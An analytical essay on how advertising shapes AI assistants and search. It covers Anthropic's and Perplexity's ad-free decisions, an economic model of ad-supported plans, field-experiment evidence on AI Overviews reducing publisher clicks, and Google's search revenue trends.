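Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page were doctoral students at Stanford when they described their prototype search engine in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998). In an appendix, they predicted that search engines that depend on advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". Their prototype's top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phone calls distract drivers. A search engine would have struggled to justify that result to phone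 companies that bought its advertisements.

Brin and Page noticed that a major search engine didn't return a large airline's homepage when someone searched for the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive advertisement on that search, which a better search engine would have made unnecessary. They concluded that better search needs fewer advertisements, and some analysts now say something similar about AI answers. But Brin and Page thought advertisers would always pay to promote something new or win a rival's customers.

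The airline story is weak evidence of bias, because search engines at the time often gave bad results anyway. The same paper reports that most major commercial search engines returned nothing from whitehouse.gov for the search "bill clinton", and presumably nobody had paid for that.

Brin and Page expected blatant bias to hurt a search engine commercially. OpenText, which reportedly sold the top places in its results, had caused an uproar and was no longer a serious competitor. But they thought the market would tolerate subtler bias, such as a small boost for friendly companies and a small penalty for their rivals, because users could hardly detect it. As a remedy, they proposed a competitive, transparent search engine run by academics.

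Instead, they founded Google later that year, and it began selling advertisements in 2000. Google labelled the advertisements and kept them apart from its unpaid results, which avoided OpenText's mistake. The worry about subtler bias has proved better founded. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping comparison service over rivals in search results, although that bias benefited Google itself, not outside advertisers. By May 2026, according to Qiu and Mei, Google was selling advertising space above, below and, in some markets, inside AI Overviews.

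### Anthropic's commitment

On 4 February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep its assistant, Claude, free of advertising. Its announcement, *Claude is a space to think*, rules out sponsored links beside conversations, answers influenced by advertisers, and product placements that users didn't ask for.

Claude can still help people find, compare and buy things, and Anthropic wants it to handle whole purchases, as long as the user, not an advertiser, starts the process. The announcement doesn't say whether Anthropic could take a commission on those purchases, and it doesn't mention products that other companies build on Anthropic's models. Anthropic also leaves room to change the promise, and says it will be open about why if it needs to do so.

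Anthropic argues that advertisements would be out of place in many conversations with Claude. Its own analysis found that an appreciable share were sensitive or deeply personal, and many others involved difficult work. Anthropic also points out that developers don't fully understand how the goals they set for a model affect its behaviour, so training one with advertising in mind could have unpredictable results.

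The main argument for assistants without advertising is that advertising changes an assistant's incentives. Suppose a user mentions sleeping badly. An assistant without advertising would look for the likely cause, such as stress or bad habits, while one with advertising would have a reason to look for something to sell. The user couldn't easily tell which the assistant had done. The argument applies most directly to advertising that affects the assistant's answers, which OpenAI says it does not allow in ChatGPT.

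Anthropic also objects to separate, labelled advertisements, because they reward a company for keeping people in the app. The most useful conversation may be short, which leaves room for fewer advertisements. Anthropic accepts that some advertising, such as sponsored content that users choose to see, might avoid part of the problem, but it refuses that too, arguing that advertising tends to expand once a company has built it into its revenue targets. The announcement gives no example of a product where this happened, though Google's history since 1998 would have been an obvious one.

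Anthropic benefits from the contrast with OpenAI, which introduced advertisements in ChatGPT the same month. That doesn't make Anthropic's reasons wrong, but the company has as much of a stake in the question as the companies that sell advertising.

### Perplexity tried advertisements and stopped

Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, began testing advertisements in the United States in 2024. The ads were sponsored follow-up questions below an answer. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI launches ad program with sponsored follow-up questions* gives the example "How can I use Indeed to enhance my job search?", from a campaign for the job site Indeed. Whole Foods also took part. Perplexity told advertisers that its users were unusually rich and educated, with 65% working in high-income professions such as medicine and law.

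When Perplexity began testing ads, it said it needed the revenue to pay publishers because subscriptions alone didn't bring in enough, according to Search Engine Land's *Perplexity begins testing ads as sponsored follow-up questions*.

Emarketer reports that Perplexity's head of advertising left within nine months and that the company stopped taking new advertisers in October 2025. The following month, the University of Chicago's Polsky Center (2025) reported that Perplexity was instead looking to subscriptions and "usage-based value," for example when its assistant finds a discount or completes a purchase.

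In February 2026, Perplexity's executives told reporters that the company was giving up advertising. One said that ads would make users "just start doubting everything", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Perplexity Rolls Back AI Ads to Prioritize User Experience*. Another didn't rule out bringing them back. Perplexity now relies mainly on subscriptions, which cost $20 to $200 a month. The Decoder's *Perplexity pulls advertising from its search engine, calling itself an "accuracy business"* reports that the company has more than 100 million users.

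Perplexity's explanation is hard to assess. The company may have found that advertisements damaged trust, but it published no figures, and its trouble selling them gave it another reason to stop. Its exit is stronger evidence that advertising on a small assistant is hard to sell than that users won't accept it. Perplexity originally sold advertisements to pay the websites it draws on, and it remains unclear how an assistant without advertising would pay them.

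### When does a company offer a plan without advertising?

*Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out which plans the owner of an assistant would offer. The model has one company with no competitors and a large number of users. Users differ only in how much they value a better assistant, and this value, θ (theta), is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The company knows how θ is distributed but not any individual's value, so it publishes a menu of plans and lets people choose one or leave. Advertisers provide revenue but make no decisions.

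For each plan the company chooses three things:

- the quality, *q*, which it can raise with a more capable model, more computing per answer or a higher usage limit
- the amount of advertising, *α*, from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum)
- the subscription price, *T*, which can be zero.

A user's benefit and the company's advertising revenue from that user are:

**benefit = θ × q × (1 − δα) − T**

**advertising revenue = λqα + r(α − α²/2)**

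Here δ is the share of the assistant's quality that users lose at the maximum amount of advertising. They might lose it because sponsorship makes the advice worse, because they trust the advice less, or because they stop telling the assistant things they don't want advertisers to use. λ measures how much more advertising earns when the assistant is better, and *r* measures what advertising earns regardless of quality. Supplying quality *q* costs the company *q*²/2, so each improvement costs more than the last.

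If the company could sell only subscriptions, it would serve just the half of users with θ above 0.5. It could offer everyone else a cheap plan, but some of its best customers would switch to it, and the company would lose more from them than it gained from new subscribers. Advertising changes this calculation because the company earns something from people who pay little or nothing.

The main result is that plans with and without advertising exist side by side when:

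**λ + r < δ**

The keenest user, with θ = 1, gets quality of 1 on a plan without advertising. Showing this user a small amount of advertising, *α*, would earn the company about (λ + *r*) × *α*. It would also make the service worth δ × *α* less to the user, so the company would have to cut the price by that amount. If δ is larger than λ + *r*, advertising to this user loses money. If δ is smaller, even the most expensive plan carries advertisements.

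In one example from Ji and colleagues, δ is 0.6, λ is 0.2 and *r* is 0.15. Since λ + *r* is less than δ, the company offers both kinds of plan, and users divide into four groups. The cut-offs between the groups are ½ − λ/(2(1 − δ)) = 0.25, ½ + λ/(2δ) ≈ 0.67 and (2δ + λ + √(λ² + 4δ*r*))/(4δ) ≈ 0.85.

| Value placed on quality (θ) | Share of users | What they get | Compared with subscriptions only |
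|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 25% | A free plan with maximum advertising and no useful service | No change |
| 0.25 to 0.67 | 42% | Useful service with maximum advertising, at a low price | Better off |
| 0.67 to 0.85 | 18% | Better service with less advertising, at a higher price | Worse off |
| Above 0.85 | 15% | The best service with no advertising, at the highest prices | Worse off |

People who never see an advertisement are worse off because the plans just below theirs have got worse. They are less tempted to switch down, so the company can charge them more for the same service. In this example, the keenest user pays 0.79 instead of 0.75, which is like a $30 subscription rising to $31.50.

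In the example, users as a whole are about 17% worse off, although more of them gain than lose. The company gains more than users lose overall, and Ji and colleagues prove that this is true whenever λ + *r* is below δ.

The company in this model never drops advertising, because showing advertisements to people who would otherwise bring in no revenue is always profitable. Anthropic's policy would therefore be a mistake under the model's assumptions, but those assumptions leave out most of Anthropic's argument. The company commits to its menu in advance, so it can't promise light advertising and add more later. Advertisements on the free plan don't reduce subscribers' trust in the paid plan. The company also has no competitors, so it can't win customers from them by refusing advertising.

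The model does give some support to limits on advertising. When δ is 0.9, λ is 0.5 and *r* is 0.18, advertising does far more damage. Users' total benefit is 0.032 with unlimited advertising, 0.042 with none, and 0.049 with a cap of 0.78. In this case a ban is better for users than no rule, but a moderate cap is better still because it preserves some of the money that funds service for people at the bottom.

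### Who pays for free users?

The most common objection to assistants without advertising is that many people can't or won't pay for one. In the example above, a quarter of all users (those with θ between 0.25 and 0.5) get useful service because of advertising but would get none from a company that sold only subscriptions. OpenAI made the trade-off explicit when it launched advertising, by letting people on ChatGPT's free plan turn the advertisements off if they accepted fewer messages a day.

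Anthropic also has a free version of Claude, which its paying customers subsidise. It says it may add cheaper subscriptions and regional pricing, and it gives non-profits a large discount. How many free users the subscribers can support depends on how much each free user costs. Suppose the company earns $10 a month from each subscriber after expenses and spends $1 a month on each free user. Each subscriber can then support 10 free users. If advertising earned 50 cents a month from each free user, each subscriber could support 20.

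So far advertising in ChatGPT earns much less than that. An annualized run rate of $1 billion is under 9 cents a month for each of its more than one billion weekly users. Some of them pay for plans without advertising, so the figure for those who see advertisements is higher. But at 9 cents, advertising would let the subscriber in the example support about 11 free users instead of 10. The argument that advertising pays for free access therefore depends on advertising revenue growing a great deal, which it may well do.

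AI companies plan to spend much larger sums on computing. Ji and colleagues cite a Reuters report that OpenAI expected to spend about $600 billion through 2030. Futurism's *Going the Other Way* expresses doubt that Perplexity and Anthropic can persuade investors that subscriptions will cover their costs. Cheaper computing would help. In the example, halving the cost of quality raises the share of users on ad-free plans from 15% to 22%. The bottom quarter still get nothing useful, because the cut-off for useful service doesn't depend on the cost of computing.

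Other companies might also pay for free users. Perplexity intends to keep its free version and fund it through partnerships with device makers, according to The Deep View's *Perplexity shuns ads for enterprises, devices* (2026). It has tried something similar with Airtel, India's second-largest mobile operator, which offered its 360 million customers a free year of Perplexity Pro, normally about $200. 中财网's *Perplexity印度免费AI一年后收入不降反升60%* (2026) reports that monthly users in India rose from a peak of 2.6 million before the offer to 22 million. In July 2026, after the offer had closed to new customers, 14 million remained. Subscription and in-app revenue there grew by about 60% once the promotion ended. Some of that money may have come from people who forgot to cancel, and a 60% rise from a small base would pay for very few free users.

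### Does mixed revenue protect trust?

OpenAI argues that earning money from several sources protects users' trust because the company doesn't have to rely on advertising. This argument has some merit, since a company with a large subscription business can afford to reject an advertiser or withdraw a format that users hate, while one that sells only advertising may not be able to.

An extra dollar from advertising is just as attractive to a company that has other revenue. The company holds back because more advertising might cost it money elsewhere, for example if subscribers cancel. But subscribers who never see the advertisements may not notice what happens on the free plan, and business customers may not care.

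A company that sells both advertising and ad-free subscriptions also has a conflict of interest, because it has less reason to make the advertising pleasant. In the model, its users in the third group get a less capable assistant than a subscription-only company would give them, and they see advertisements, which makes the most expensive plan look better.

Surveys suggest that advertising could reduce users' trust. Emarketer cites an Ipsos poll in which 63% of US adults said advertisements in AI search results would make them trust the results less. In another survey, cited by Ji and colleagues, 27% of 1,000 US users of AI assistants said they would be less willing to use personalization if advertising arrived. If they followed through, assistants would have less of the personal detail that is supposed to make their advertisements valuable. However, survey answers are a poor guide to behavior,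 and ChatGPT remains hugely popular despite its advertisements.

### What refusing costs

Anthropic gives up much less by refusing advertising than OpenAI or Google would. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* reports that businesses provide more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue. It also cites a forecast that 5.4% of US internet users will use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT. If Claude earned as much from advertising per user as ChatGPT does, those shares imply about $150 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). At that rate, advertising would add less than half a percent to annual revenue. Anthropic could easily lose more than that if business customers began to doubt whether Claude was acting in their interests.

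Google is in the opposite position, since it earns most of its revenue from advertising. OpenAI is somewhere in between. It has a large subscription business, but it also has hundreds of millions of users who pay nothing, and without advertising it would have to support them with subscription revenue.

Refusing advertising doesn't remove every conflict of interest. Anthropic increasingly charges for usage, measured in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* points out that Anthropic earns more when customers use more tokens per task. A company paid this way has a reason to sell long answers and elaborate solutions where short ones would do. Business customers can at least see the bill and compare it with a competitor's, whereas someone whose assistant has steered them towards an advertiser's mattress may never find out.

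## Do answers take clicks from advertisements or only from unpaid links?

AI Overviews reduce clicks on unpaid links to publishers' sites, but it is less clear whether they also reduce clicks on Google's advertisements. The best evidence comes from *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), a field experiment with 1,065 people in the United States. On searches where AI Overviews appeared, they cut clicks on unpaid links by about 40%, and the researchers detected no change in clicks on advertisements. But people click on advertisements so rarely that the experiment could have missed a loss large enough to matter to Google.

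### How the experiment worked

Google decides which searches get an AI Overview, so comparing searches that have one with searches that don't is misleading. People who ask how long to boil an egg would probably click less than people looking for a hotel even without overviews. Agarwal and Sen avoided this problem by hiding overviews from randomly chosen people.

The researchers recruited participants in January 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use a desktop computer, with Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, and to have browsed regularly over the previous 20 days. PPC Land reports that 3,710 people started the screening, and that the researchers removed 19 who worked for Google rating search results.

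Each participant installed a browser extension, a small program that can read web pages and change them as they load. It recorded what people searched for, what they clicked and which websites they visited. For two weeks, each person had one of three versions of Google, assigned at random:

- Normal Google (36% chance, 396 people), with AI Overviews wherever Google showed them.
- Google without overviews (36% chance, 374 people). The extension removed each overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap.
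- AI Mode for every search (28% chance, 295 people).

More than 95% of people with either version of the ordinary results page said they had noticed no change or weren't sure, so they are unlikely to have clicked differently because they had guessed the study's purpose.

The extension could tell when Google had tried to show an overview, even to people who never saw it. This let the researchers compare the same kind of search in both groups, using a simple equation:

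**clicks in a search = γ + β × H + error**

H is 1 for people whose overviews the extension hid and 0 for people with normal Google, so γ (gamma) is the average number of clicks with overviews and β (beta) is the change from hiding them. One person's searches tend to resemble each other, so the researchers calculated margins of error by person instead of treating every search as independent.

Organic clicks were similar in both groups, at 0.63 and 0.66 per search, when searches triggered no overview and the extension had nothing to hide. This suggests that the groups were alike to begin with.

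### What hiding the overviews changed

The researchers published their first results in April 2026 and revised them in June. The revision covers 68,089 searches, about 2,000 fewer than before, and the averages changed slightly. Many people, including Xu and colleagues, still quote the April figures of 38% and 33%.

| Per search that triggered an AI Overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden | Effect of showing it |
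|---|---|---|---|
| Organic clicks (April) | 0.38 | 0.61 | −38% |
| Organic clicks (June) | 0.37 | 0.62 | −39.8% |
| Zero-click searches (April) | 72% | 54% | +33% |
| Zero-click searches (June) | 73% | 54% | +34.5% |
| Sponsored clicks (April) | 0.02 | 0.02 | None detected |

The study counts any search without an organic click as a zero-click search, even if the user clicked on an advertisement.

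Hiding overviews raised organic clicks from 0.37 to 0.62. This difference is a 68% gain from hiding overviews but a 40% loss from showing them, because the two percentages have different baselines. The revised study's figure of 88% for overviews at the top of the page is also a gain from hiding them. The equivalent loss from showing them was 47% in the April data.

Those top-of-page overviews account for almost all of the effect. When an overview appeared at the top, clicks on the first organic result fell from 0.23 to 0.12 per search. Overviews further down made no measurable difference. But Google chooses where to put them, so moving them down wouldn't necessarily restore the clicks.

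The April version also gives average clicks per person over the two weeks. People with normal Google made 16 organic clicks from searches that triggered overviews, and people without overviews made 7.6 more (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.5). Overviews therefore cut a person's clicks on these searches by 32%, with a range of roughly 18% to 42% if the average of 16 is treated as exact. The 32% is lower than the per-search figure because people without overviews also happened to search slightly less.

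People without overviews made five fewer searches than the 98 made by people with normal Google, with a confidence interval from 22 fewer to 12 more. The researchers report no effect on how often people search, but the interval is wide enough that overviews could still be encouraging a good deal of extra searching, as Google says they do.

After the two weeks, the researchers swapped the groups, so that people who had seen overviews no longer did. About 60% of participants kept the extension, and the results were similar.

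Participants didn't seem to miss the overviews. Both groups gave Google about 4 out of 5 for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. In an interview for Seufert's *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Agarwal pointed out that people may forget a small convenience by the time they fill in a survey two weeks later.

### Could the experiment have missed a loss of sponsored clicks?

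People clicked on an advertisement in only about 2 of every 100 searches that triggered an overview. The April data contain 29,423 of these searches, which implies roughly 590 sponsored clicks, or 295 in each group. Even if every click were independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 48 clicks, or 16% of a group's total. The true margin is probably wider, because some people click on far more advertisements than others. Overviews could therefore have reduced sponsored clicks by 10% or 15% without the experiment detecting it. Agarwal and Sen warn that detecting smaller effects on sponsored clicks may require more data.

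*AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), the plan registered before the experiment, estimated that 125 people per group would be enough to detect a change of five percentage points in clicks. Losing every sponsored click would be a change of only about two points. The actual groups were three times as large, so the experiment could detect changes smaller than five points, but the plan contains no calculation for sponsored clicks.

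The data rule out an effect as large as the 68% fall in advertisement click rates that PPC Land reports from Seer Interactive. If overviews had caused a fall that large here, people without them would have clicked on about 6 advertisements per 100 searches, but they clicked on 2. Seer measured its fall over 15 months, so other changes during that time may explain much of it.

The experiment also has little data on the searches that earn Google the most. In the revised study, 71% of the sampled searches were informational, and hiding the overview added 0.26 organic clicks per informational search. Only 12% were transactional, meaning that the person wanted to do something such as buy a product. For those searches, the researchers couldn't distinguish the effect on organic clicks from zero, let alone measure the effect on sponsored clicks.

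The extension hid the overview but left the rest of the page, including the advertisements, as Google had built it. The experiment therefore can't show whether Google sells fewer advertisements on pages with overviews or puts them in worse places. The position of the advertisements probably matters. Of the 164 pages on which Xu and colleagues found both an overview and a sponsored link, only 39 had an advertisement above the overview.

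Ad prices also stayed fixed, since hiding overviews from a few hundred people gave Google's advertisers no reason to change their bids. If overviews make the remaining clicks more or less valuable, advertisers will adjust what they pay over months. A two-week experiment can't capture that adjustment, or people gradually moving their shopping to another service.

Finally, everyone in the study used a desktop computer. On a phone, an overview fills much more of the screen and can push the advertisements below it out of sight, so the loss of sponsored clicks could well be larger.

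### AI Mode

People who had to use AI Mode made 0.36 organic clicks per search in the revised study, compared with 0.53 for people with normal Google. These averages cover all searches, whether or not they would have triggered an overview. In the April version, 70% of AI Mode searches led to no organic click, compared with 60% on normal Google.

The true gap may be larger because the researchers counted a whole AI Mode conversation, including any follow-up questions, as one search. This gave each AI Mode search more chances to produce a click.

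However, this part of the experiment is much less reliable, because many people dropped out. Some removed the extension, and others installed another that forced Google back to a plain list of links. The people who stayed may have been unusual. Even they rated AI Mode more than a point lower than normal Google for satisfaction and quality of information. They had to use it even when they only wanted to reach a particular website, so their ratings are weak evidence of how people would rate AI Mode when they choose it for a suitable question.

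The comparison includes visits to outside websites but not sponsored clicks. It supports the prediction that publishers will lose more as people move to AI Mode, but it doesn't support any particular prediction about Google's income.

### Evidence from a panel and from Wikipedia

Very few people click the links in Google's AI overviews, although Google argues that these links send readers to websites. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages That Produce an AI*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) followed 900 US adults, recruited to represent the population, throughout March 2025. About 1% of visits to a page with an overview led to a click on a source it cited. People clicked on a search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. They ended their browsing session in 26% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with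 16% of visits to pages without one.

These differences remained after the team adjusted for the length and wording of searches and people's individual habits. But Google chose which searches got overviews, so the study can't show how many clicks the overviews removed. The team collected the result pages in April, up to six weeks after people had seen them, and some pages may have gained or lost an overview in between. It recorded at most three cited sources per overview, so it would have missed clicks on any others.

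Agarwal and Sen report that links inside overviews supplied about 8% of all clicks in the field experiment. This isn't directly comparable with the 1% figure, which is a share of visits. In the panel, about one in nine clicks on pages with an overview went to a cited source, which is close to the experiment's 8%.

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) measured the effect of overviews on one website, Wikipedia. It compared visits from search engines to English articles with visits to the German and French versions of the same articles, before and after Google launched overviews in the United States in May 2024. Most readers of the German and French editions lived in countries that did not have overviews at the time. If English visits fell by 8% and German visits by 3%, for example, the estimated effect of overviews would be a fall of about 5%.

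English search visits fell by 5.45% relative to German (95% confidence interval 3.3% to 7.6%) and by 4.82% relative to French (95% confidence interval 2.2% to 7.3%). The percentage change is 100 × (e^β − 1), where β is the coefficient the model estimates for each comparison. For the comparison with German, β was −0.0561.

An earlier version of the study, from February 2026, estimated a 15% loss by comparing total page views in English with those in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese. In the revised study, a comparison with Japanese alone still gives a fall of 16.5%, so the estimate depends heavily on the comparison language. The smaller estimates stay clearly below zero only if any drift between editions after May 2024 that was unrelated to overviews was no more than 35% to 40% as large as the biggest change before then.

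A 5% fall is compatible with the 40% fall in the experiment, because most of Wikipedia's search visits in 2024 didn't involve an overview. Suppose half the search visits to English articles came from the United States, and a fifth of the searches behind those visits triggered an overview. Losing 40% of the visits from those searches would reduce total search visits by 4%.

### Do people who adopt assistants search less?

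Standalone assistants could reduce sponsored clicks by replacing the search itself. Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Search*, looked for this effect in browsing records from the US panel of comScore, a company that measures internet use. They identified 4,394 people who began using an assistant regularly between August 2023 and January 2024, and compared their browsing in the 12 weeks before and after with that of people who hadn't yet started.

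Adopters visited more websites for several weeks. Their use of search engines rose briefly and then declined, but the later estimates are too noisy to show whether it ended up lower than before. The team cites other research, based on comScore data, which found that people searched less after adoption.

The increase doesn't show that assistants lead people to visit more websites. People may start using an assistant when they face a complicated task, such as planning a move, which would have taken them to more websites anyway. The number of different websites is also a poor measure of publishers' income. Someone who looks at one page on each of ten websites sees fewer advertisements than someone who reads 30 pages across three websites. The people studied also adopted assistants in 2023 and early 2024, when assistants were much less able to replace a search.

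In May 2025, the team began following a smaller, more recent group of 226 Chrome users. Those who used assistants did so in only about 8% of their browsing sessions, and most of those sessions also included a search engine. Sessions with an AI Overview involved more websites than sessions without one, even after the team adjusted for session length. This is consistent with the field experiment, because an overview can remove one click from a session that includes many other searches. Google also tends to show overviews for questions that need more research.

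### What the lost visits cost publishers

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate what a typical publisher earns from display advertising per 1,000 page views:

**5.22 advertising spaces × share of spaces sold × publisher's 70% share × CPM**

If publishers sell 75% to 90% of their ad spaces at a CPM of $3.28 to $9.37, they earn $8.99 to $30.81 per 1,000 page views. Wikipedia carries no advertising, but a commercial publisher that lost as many visits as Wikipedia did, about 100 million a month, would earn $0.9 million to $3.1 million less each month.

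The same rates can be used to estimate the value of the clicks lost in the field experiment. For every 1,000 searches that trigger an overview, websites lose about 250 organic clicks. If each click would have led to one page with advertising, publishers lose $2.25 to $7.70. If only half of the clicks would have led to such a page, roughly the share that Xu and colleagues found among cited pages, the loss could be as low as $1.12. The loss would be higher if visitors would also have read other pages or become subscribers.

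Losses vary widely between publishers. Sports websites supplied a third of the citations that Xu and colleagues collected, and 60% of the cited sports pages carried advertising, compared with 28% of health pages. Xu and colleagues also describe two publishers that blame overviews for heavy losses: the music site Stereogum, which lost 70% of its advertising revenue, and the travel blog The Planet D, which closed after losing 90% of its traffic. Digital Content Next, a trade association, found a much smaller typical loss, with a median fall of 10% in visits from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025 compared with a year earlier. Digiday reports that 19 of the association's roughly 40 members took part. None of these figures separates the effect of overviews from other causes.

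Google's head of search, Liz Reid, says outside studies "inaccurately suggest dramatic declines in aggregate traffic". She also argues that overviews produce "higher-quality clicks" from people who stay longer and are more likely to buy, according to PPC Land. If overviews mainly removed clicks from people who leave a website at once, the lost clicks would be worth less to publishers than the remaining ones.

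The revised experiment tested this by comparing how often visitors pressed the back button, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything, and how long they stayed. The researchers found no meaningful difference between the groups on any of these measures. If overviews had mainly removed quick exits, such exits would have made up a smaller share of the remaining visits. For example, if 20 of 62 visits without overviews ended within ten seconds, and overviews removed 25 visits, mostly of this kind, few quick exits would remain among the other 37.

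They couldn't see purchases, however. Sen told Seufert that Google may measure quality differently or look at particular groups of users. A shop might gain from fewer visitors if they were more likely to buy, and Google could show this by publishing sales per visit. A publisher that depends on display advertising would need to earn 68% more from each remaining visit to make up for the ones it lost, which seems unlikely when people stay no longer than before.

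Google may also have lost money. It loses its share of the revenue from many of the advertisements that publishers no longer show. The experiment would probably not have detected a 10% fall in sponsored clicks on Google's own pages. Since 1,000 searches with overviews produce about 20 of these clicks, such a fall would cost Google $4 at $2 per click, the invented price from the earlier example. Publishers lose about as much on the same searches, but $4 is a far smaller share of Google's income than of theirs.

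## Does an AI answer earn Google as much as a page of links?

Google says that searches with AI Overviews earn about as much as ordinary searches, and that searches in AI Mode earn less. It hasn't published revenue per query for either. Its total search revenue is still growing, but the 12% growth in the third quarter of 2026 was the slowest of the year.

### Where Google puts the advertisements

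Ads above and below an AI Overview work like those on any results page. Inside the overview, Google matches ads to the answer as well as to the query. If someone asks why their bread doesn't rise and the overview gives old yeast as the cause, an ad for yeast could appear there, although the user never mentioned yeast.

An advertiser that bids only on exact phrases can't compete for a place inside the overview. In May 2025, when Google extended these advertisements to desktop computers in the United States and began testing advertisements in AI Mode, it made three kinds of campaign eligible:

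- search campaigns that use AI Max or "broad match", a setting that lets Google show an advertisement for related searches that don't contain the advertiser's keyword
- Shopping campaigns, which show products and prices from a retailer's catalogue
- Performance Max campaigns, in which the advertiser supplies a budget, text and pictures, and Google's software decides where to show them.

In AI Mode, ads appear below the answer or within it. In the United States, Google has since introduced "multi-turn" ads, which can appear as a conversation goes on, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search*.

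In 2025 advertisers couldn't buy ads in AI Overviews separately, and Google didn't break out how ads there performed. An advertiser who suspected that clicks from AI answers led to fewer sales therefore had no direct way to bid less for them. Cost per click (CPC) is a poor guide to what those clicks are worth, because it averages them with clicks from ordinary results.

### What Google says about AI Overviews

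On earnings calls in 2025, Google's Philipp Schindler told analysts that AI Overviews made money at about the same rate as ordinary search. The field experiment described above detected no change in sponsored clicks, which is consistent with his statement, but it could have missed a fall of 10% or more.

Schindler didn't explain which searches he was comparing. A comparison of averages could mislead, because Google decides which searches get an overview. If it added overviews to more searches by people about to buy something, the average revenue of searches with overviews would rise even if every overview cost Google money.

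Even a small difference covered by "approximately" could also be a lot of money. If half of Google's search revenue came from pages with overviews, earning 3% less on those pages would cost it about $950 million a quarter. In July 2026, even as overviews spread to more commercial queries, Schindler was vaguer, calling the revenue from these searches encouraging, according to PPC Land.

### Clicks and prices in the third quarter

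Alphabet reported third-quarter search revenue of $63.35 billion in its earnings release. Paid clicks rose 8% and cost per click rose 4%, according to Rijo, citing the quarterly report Alphabet filed with regulators. Together, these increases account for the 12% growth in revenue (1.08 × 1.04 ≈ 1.12).

The table below compares this with earlier periods. The click figures for 2025 come from YCharts' *Alphabet Inc Cl A (GOOGL)*, a page of company statistics, and the revenue figures come from Alphabet's published results (2025, 2026). Entries marked "est." are estimated from the other figures.

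| Period | Paid clicks | Cost per click | Search revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | +4% | +7% (est.) | +12% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | +7% | +7% (est.) | +15% |
| First half of 2026 | +12% to 13% (est.) | +4% to 5% (est.) | +18% |
| First nine months of 2026 | +11% | +4% | +16% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | +8% | +4% | +12% |

Most of the slowdown during 2026 was in clicks. But clicks still grew slightly faster in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while price growth nearly halved. Clicks also grew twice as fast as in the second quarter of 2025, when Google had just opened AI Mode to all US users. This growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI answers are already wiping out sponsored clicks, though clicks might have grown even faster without those answers.

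Pichai said that the number of queries was growing at its fastest rate in five years, Xinhua reported, but he didn't give the rate. If queries grew by more than 12%, Google earned less per query than a year before. If they grew by 20%, for example, paid clicks per query fell by 10% and revenue per query by about 7%. Even if he had given the rate, the comparison would be uncertain, because the count may include follow-up questions in AI Mode.

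Paid clicks also include some clicks on ads outside search, such as those in Gmail and Google Maps. If 90% of paid clicks came from search pages and clicks elsewhere grew by 30%, the 8% total growth would mean that clicks on search pages grew by only 5.6%.

### Why growth slowed

Search revenue had grown 17% in the second quarter, so growth fell by five percentage points in three months. Schindler gave four reasons, which Forrester sets out:

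- Exchange rates moved against Google. Schindler called this the largest single cause.
- Some retailers in Asia and the Pacific cut their advertising after the European Union ended a customs exemption for cheap imports.
- Media and entertainment companies had spent heavily during the football World Cup, and their spending returned to normal.
- AI Mode queries grew quickly and earned less than ordinary ones.

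Forrester estimates that exchange rates explain one or two of the five points. Alphabet's total revenue grew by 24% in the second quarter, or 23% without currency effects, and by 25% in the third quarter with or without them. Exchange rates went from helping growth a little to hurting it a little. Alphabet doesn't publish a separate figure for search, so Forrester assumes that search is about as exposed to currencies as the rest of the company.

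The click figures also suggest that currency was only part of the cause. A weaker yen lowers the dollar value of a click in Tokyo but doesn't reduce the number of clicks. Exchange rates should therefore show up in cost per click (CPC), whose growth barely changed between the first half of the year and the third quarter. They could have had a larger effect only if prices in local currencies began rising faster at the same time and offset it.

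Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, added that search revenue had begun to speed up in the third quarter of 2025, which made the comparison harder. Search revenue was about 30% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than two years earlier ($63.3 billion against $48.5 billion), and about 28% higher in the third quarter ($63.35 billion against $49.4 billion). Measured over two years, growth slowed by about two points instead of five, which leaves a much smaller slowdown that AI Mode could have caused.

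### When does a cheaper query cost Google money?

According to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026), Schindler also said that most AI Mode queries are "incremental", meaning that people wouldn't otherwise have made them. These queries can't reduce Google's revenue, however little they earn, so AI Mode can reduce it only through queries that replace ordinary searches.

Let *f* be the revenue from an average AI Mode query as a fraction of the revenue from the ordinary query it might replace, and let *s* be the share of AI Mode queries that do replace one. Then:

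**change in revenue per AI Mode query = (f − s) × revenue per ordinary query**

Suppose an ordinary query earns 10 cents and an AI Mode query earns 4 cents, so *f* is 0.4. A hundred AI Mode queries bring in $4. If 30 of them replace ordinary queries, Google loses the $3 those would have earned and is $1 better off overall. If 60 do, it loses $6 and is $2 worse off.

If most AI Mode queries are incremental, *s* is below 0.5. So if AI Mode reduced Google's search revenue, *f* must be even lower, meaning that an AI Mode query earns less than half as much as the query it might replace. Schindler may have meant only that revenue didn't grow as fast as queries, in which case AI Mode could already be adding to revenue. Google could settle the question by publishing *f* and *s*, but it hasn't yet disclosed even the size of the gap.

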